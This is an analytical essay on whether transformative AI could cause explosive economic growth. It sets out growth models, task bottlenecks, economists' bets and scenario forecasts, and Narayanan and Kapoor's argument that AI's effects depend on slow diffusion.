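If machines can do everything workers do, doubling the machines doubles output. The economy can then grow for as long as people keep investing:

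growth rate = (share of output invested × output ÷ capital) − depreciation

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts American capital at about 3.5 times yearly output and depreciation at 5% a year. With those figures, a fully automated economy that invested 25% of its output would grow by only 2.1% a year. If it invested half, it would grow by 9.3%. If machines became so cheap and productive that capital was worth one year's output, investing 25% would give 20% growth. Automation therefore makes explosive growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which growth likewise depends on how saving responds.

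Like Kremer, Davidson explains the acceleration of past growth by a feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas, and those ideas let the economy support more people. The loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because a growing economy can build more machines that do the work of people. If those machines also improve technology, the growth rate itself keeps rising, as on a hyperbolic curve.

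### The tasks that stay scarce

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has lasted at least 200 years. Growth stayed steady through much of that process, and the paper explains how this could continue. When tasks depend on one another, the essential ones that are hard to improve hold back the economy. For example, free architectural drawings wouldn't produce many more houses without more builders.

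Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when more of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another. Below 1, the tasks are complements. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, and that two groups of tasks each account for half of all costs. Then:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ *a* + 0.5 ÷ *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of the two kinds of work, both starting at 1. AI now makes the first kind cheaper and cheaper, while the inputs to the second stay fixed.

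| Amount of automated work (*a*) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |

Even an unlimited, free supply of half the economy's work would only double output. Spread over 15 years, the doubling would add 4.7% a year, and then the extra growth would stop.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If the elasticity were 0.8 instead of 0.5, output could rise 16-fold, and at 0.9 it could rise 512-fold. At 1 or above there would be no limit. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The inputs to the remaining tasks may not stay fixed either. If all the costs were wages and every displaced worker moved to the other half of the economy, *b* would double and output would quadruple. The share of work left to people also matters, as it does in AI research. With fixed inputs, making 99% of tasks free raises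 output a hundredfold. The bottleneck argument is therefore much stronger for AI that can do office work than for machines that can do everything.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

People who work in AI often predict double-digit growth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10% to 15% a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think this extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They don't doubt the technology, since they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They also accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they think five assumptions must all hold for it to happen:

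- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI can produce, rather than on things that still need human contact, messy manual work or scarce materials.
- Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

If each of these five assumptions had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, there would be only a 17% chance of all five holding. But they probably aren't independent. If AI quickly automates the whole economy, it probably automates research too, so the chance of all five holding could be a good deal higher.

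Moll and Imas recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but it takes only 4.7% growth a year. At 16.6%, people would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that it is not a forecast. It would still add two or three percentage points to American growth. If the faster growth lasted, even this sceptical baseline would raise growth by more percentage points than the industrial revolution did, though by a far smaller ratio.

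Moll has also bet on his view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because output is compared with the peak, and the population includes only humans. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side. They staked $60,000 against $240,000, so they break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. *Explosive Growth Bet* records an earlier bet at the same odds, on whether world output or energy use will reach 130% of its previous peak by 2043.

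The 2026 bet doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast, because Moll would win even if the economy grew by 12% a year, a rate that would refute his essay. The odds may also understate the other side's confidence, because an extra $40,000 is worth less to someone who expects everyone to be rich by the time it is paid.

### Models with much faster growth

Epoch AI's GATE model links investment in AI to automation and economic growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth could pass 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and 30% a year at between 50% and 70%. The researchers were surprised that partial automation raised growth so much, but they consider the model's default result of 23% growth in 2027 implausible.

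Much of the gap between these results and Moll and Imas's baseline could come from how quickly automation happens. In the economy with an elasticity of 0.5, output roughly doubles if 30% of tasks become free and the displaced workers all move to the other 70%. Growth averages about 20% a year if this takes four years, and about 5% if the same automation takes 15.

Korinek, Jones and three colleagues at Anthropic cover the range with three scenarios for the United States. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that in the "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people don't yet use it for all of that work. In the "extreme" scenario, which is closest to AGI, AI outperforms people at nearly every knowledge-work task. The last column of the table converts the extra output into years of growth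 at 2%, the rate the model assumes without AI.

| Scenario | Growth in 2030 | Output in 2030 compared with no AI | Lead over the trend without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 1.6% higher | Less than a year |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 8.3% higher | 4 years |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 32% higher | 14 years |

Only the extreme scenario passes the ten-year threshold for a moderate jump, and only if the data come every few years. It doesn't quite meet Christiano's standard for a slow takeoff, because at 15.4% annual growth, output takes almost five years to double. It would make the 2033 bet very close, since output per person would rise by 15.0% a year if the population grew by a third of a percent a year, as the model's labour force does.

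The scenarios follow from a few assumptions, which the researchers combine roughly like this:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × how often people use it on them × saving each time

For the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Output rises by more than that because firms also invest in more capital. Small changes in the inputs make a large difference. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that used the same formula and reached very different forecasts. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, so the 15.4% scenario only shows what growth that fast would require.

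In the extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1% to output per worker by 2030, because experiments still need physical work. A spell of double-digit growth therefore doesn't require explosive technological progress, the last item on Moll and Imas's list, but sustaining that growth may. The extra growth from automating office work ends once AI has taken over that work. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares technologies of this sort to the light bulb, which raised growth only while people were still installing it. The paper contrasts them with general-purpose technologies and with inventions that improve research, such as the microscope, whose effects on growth last longer. Korinek and colleagues leave out robots and some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model can't be used to determine whether a surge in the late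 2020s would turn into a lasting break.

### AGI as something other than a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect no surge in economic growth. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, they argue that an invention affects the economy only through diffusion, its spread into use. Diffusion requires developing products, training workers, reorganising firms, and changing laws and customs. This took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. American factories, for example, needed about forty years to get the main benefit of electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, and people to move in the meantime to tasks that machines have not yet taken over.

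They doubt that growth would reach 10% a year even in the long run. They expect the weakest sector to hold back the others, and they don't think a shortage of new findings is what limits science. They also argue that steam power alone wasn't enough to cause an industrial revolution, since the Roman Empire had steam power and didn't industrialize.

Narayanan and Kapoor next distinguish an AI system's capability, which is its ability to solve a task, from its power to change the world around it, which depends on what people let it do. They point out that Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two. Proving a theorem takes only capability, but a system can order materials or direct experiments only if someone gives it access. Two countries could therefore have the same AI and see very different effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will have good commercial reasons to keep AI under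 supervision, and that governments can strengthen those reasons. They also expect the country that reaches AGI first to gain little lasting advantage, because knowledge of how to build models spreads within months, and they think the country that makes better use of the models will win.

It follows that people could identify a system as AGI only in retrospect, because AGI's importance lies in its effect on the world, which depends on years of choices made after the system's release. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans, and a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would have no clear end point.

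This last argument is convincing for definitions based on impact, but with a definition based on ability, people could classify a system on the day of its release. A change can also be a discontinuity even if people recognize it only in retrospect. Nobody in 1760 could have announced the start of the industrial revolution, and historians still disagree about its date. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an exception for AI that improves itself without limit. They accept that this might happen and could cause some discontinuities in AI's impact, and they want early warning systems for it.

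### Adoption, revenue and productivity so far

Consumers and firms are adopting AI quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that most companies are still experimenting or running pilots, and that about a third have begun to use AI at scale. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* calls the spread of AI "extraordinarily fast" and says it has not met the obstacles that people had expected.

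By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion a year in revenue by July, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI would take decades to yield useful products. But even if all of that revenue came from the United States, it would equal only about 0.3% of the country's roughly $30 trillion economy.

The five biggest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice that (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*). This spending can mislead anyone watching GDP for signs of AGI, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it turns out to be useful.

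AI has hardly raised productivity, the best measure of whether it helps people produce more. Carollo and colleagues judge its effect small so far, and attribute the recent pickup in American productivity growth mostly to causes that came before generative AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in May Bank of America put AI's effect on the economy at 0.1%, though the bank expects the eventual boost to be ten times as large.

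Narayanan and Kapoor would predict the weak productivity figures, but one would also see them early in the extreme scenario, in which almost all the extra growth comes after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said that the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps' starting assumptions may divide them more than their beliefs about AI do.

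In a September 2025 guide to their position, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that calling AI a normal technology doesn't mean its effects will be mundane or predictable. They also distinguished between releasing a capability and people learning to use it. A company can give hundreds of millions of users a new model overnight, but their habits and workplaces change much more slowly. This helps explain how adoption can look so fast while productivity barely grows. It also makes their view harder to test, because rapid growth in the number of users no longer counts against it, though rapid growth in productivity still would.

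### Could AGI do the work of diffusion?

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that much of the work of spreading a technology is cognitive. People had to redesign factories for electric motors and teach engineers how to install the motors, but an AI system that matched people across most cognitive tasks could study a firm, write the software the firm needed, plan the reorganisation and train the staff. Past technologies would then be a poor guide to how long AGI would take to spread.

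Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical that AI agents will be drop-in replacements for workers, and parts of diffusion depend on other people. Legislators must change laws, patients must trust new treatments, and builders must put up power lines. The bottleneck argument therefore applies to diffusion as well as to production. Suppose a technology that doubles output would normally take 30 years to spread, 20 of them spent on cognitive work and 10 on waiting for permission, construction and changes of habit. If AGI did the cognitive work ten times as fast, diffusion would take 12 years, and average growth from this source would rise from 2.3% a year to 5.9%. Even if the cognitive work took no time at all, growth would reach only 7.2%.

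The part that AGI can't speed up may take less than ten years. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu points out that economies have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Whole societies have therefore built factories, moved workers and changed their institutions at that pace. But those countries could copy technologies and ways of working from elsewhere, as British and Japanese factories did with electric power. The first economy to adopt AGI would have nobody to copy, so it would have to rely on AGI to work out the new methods as well as carry them out.
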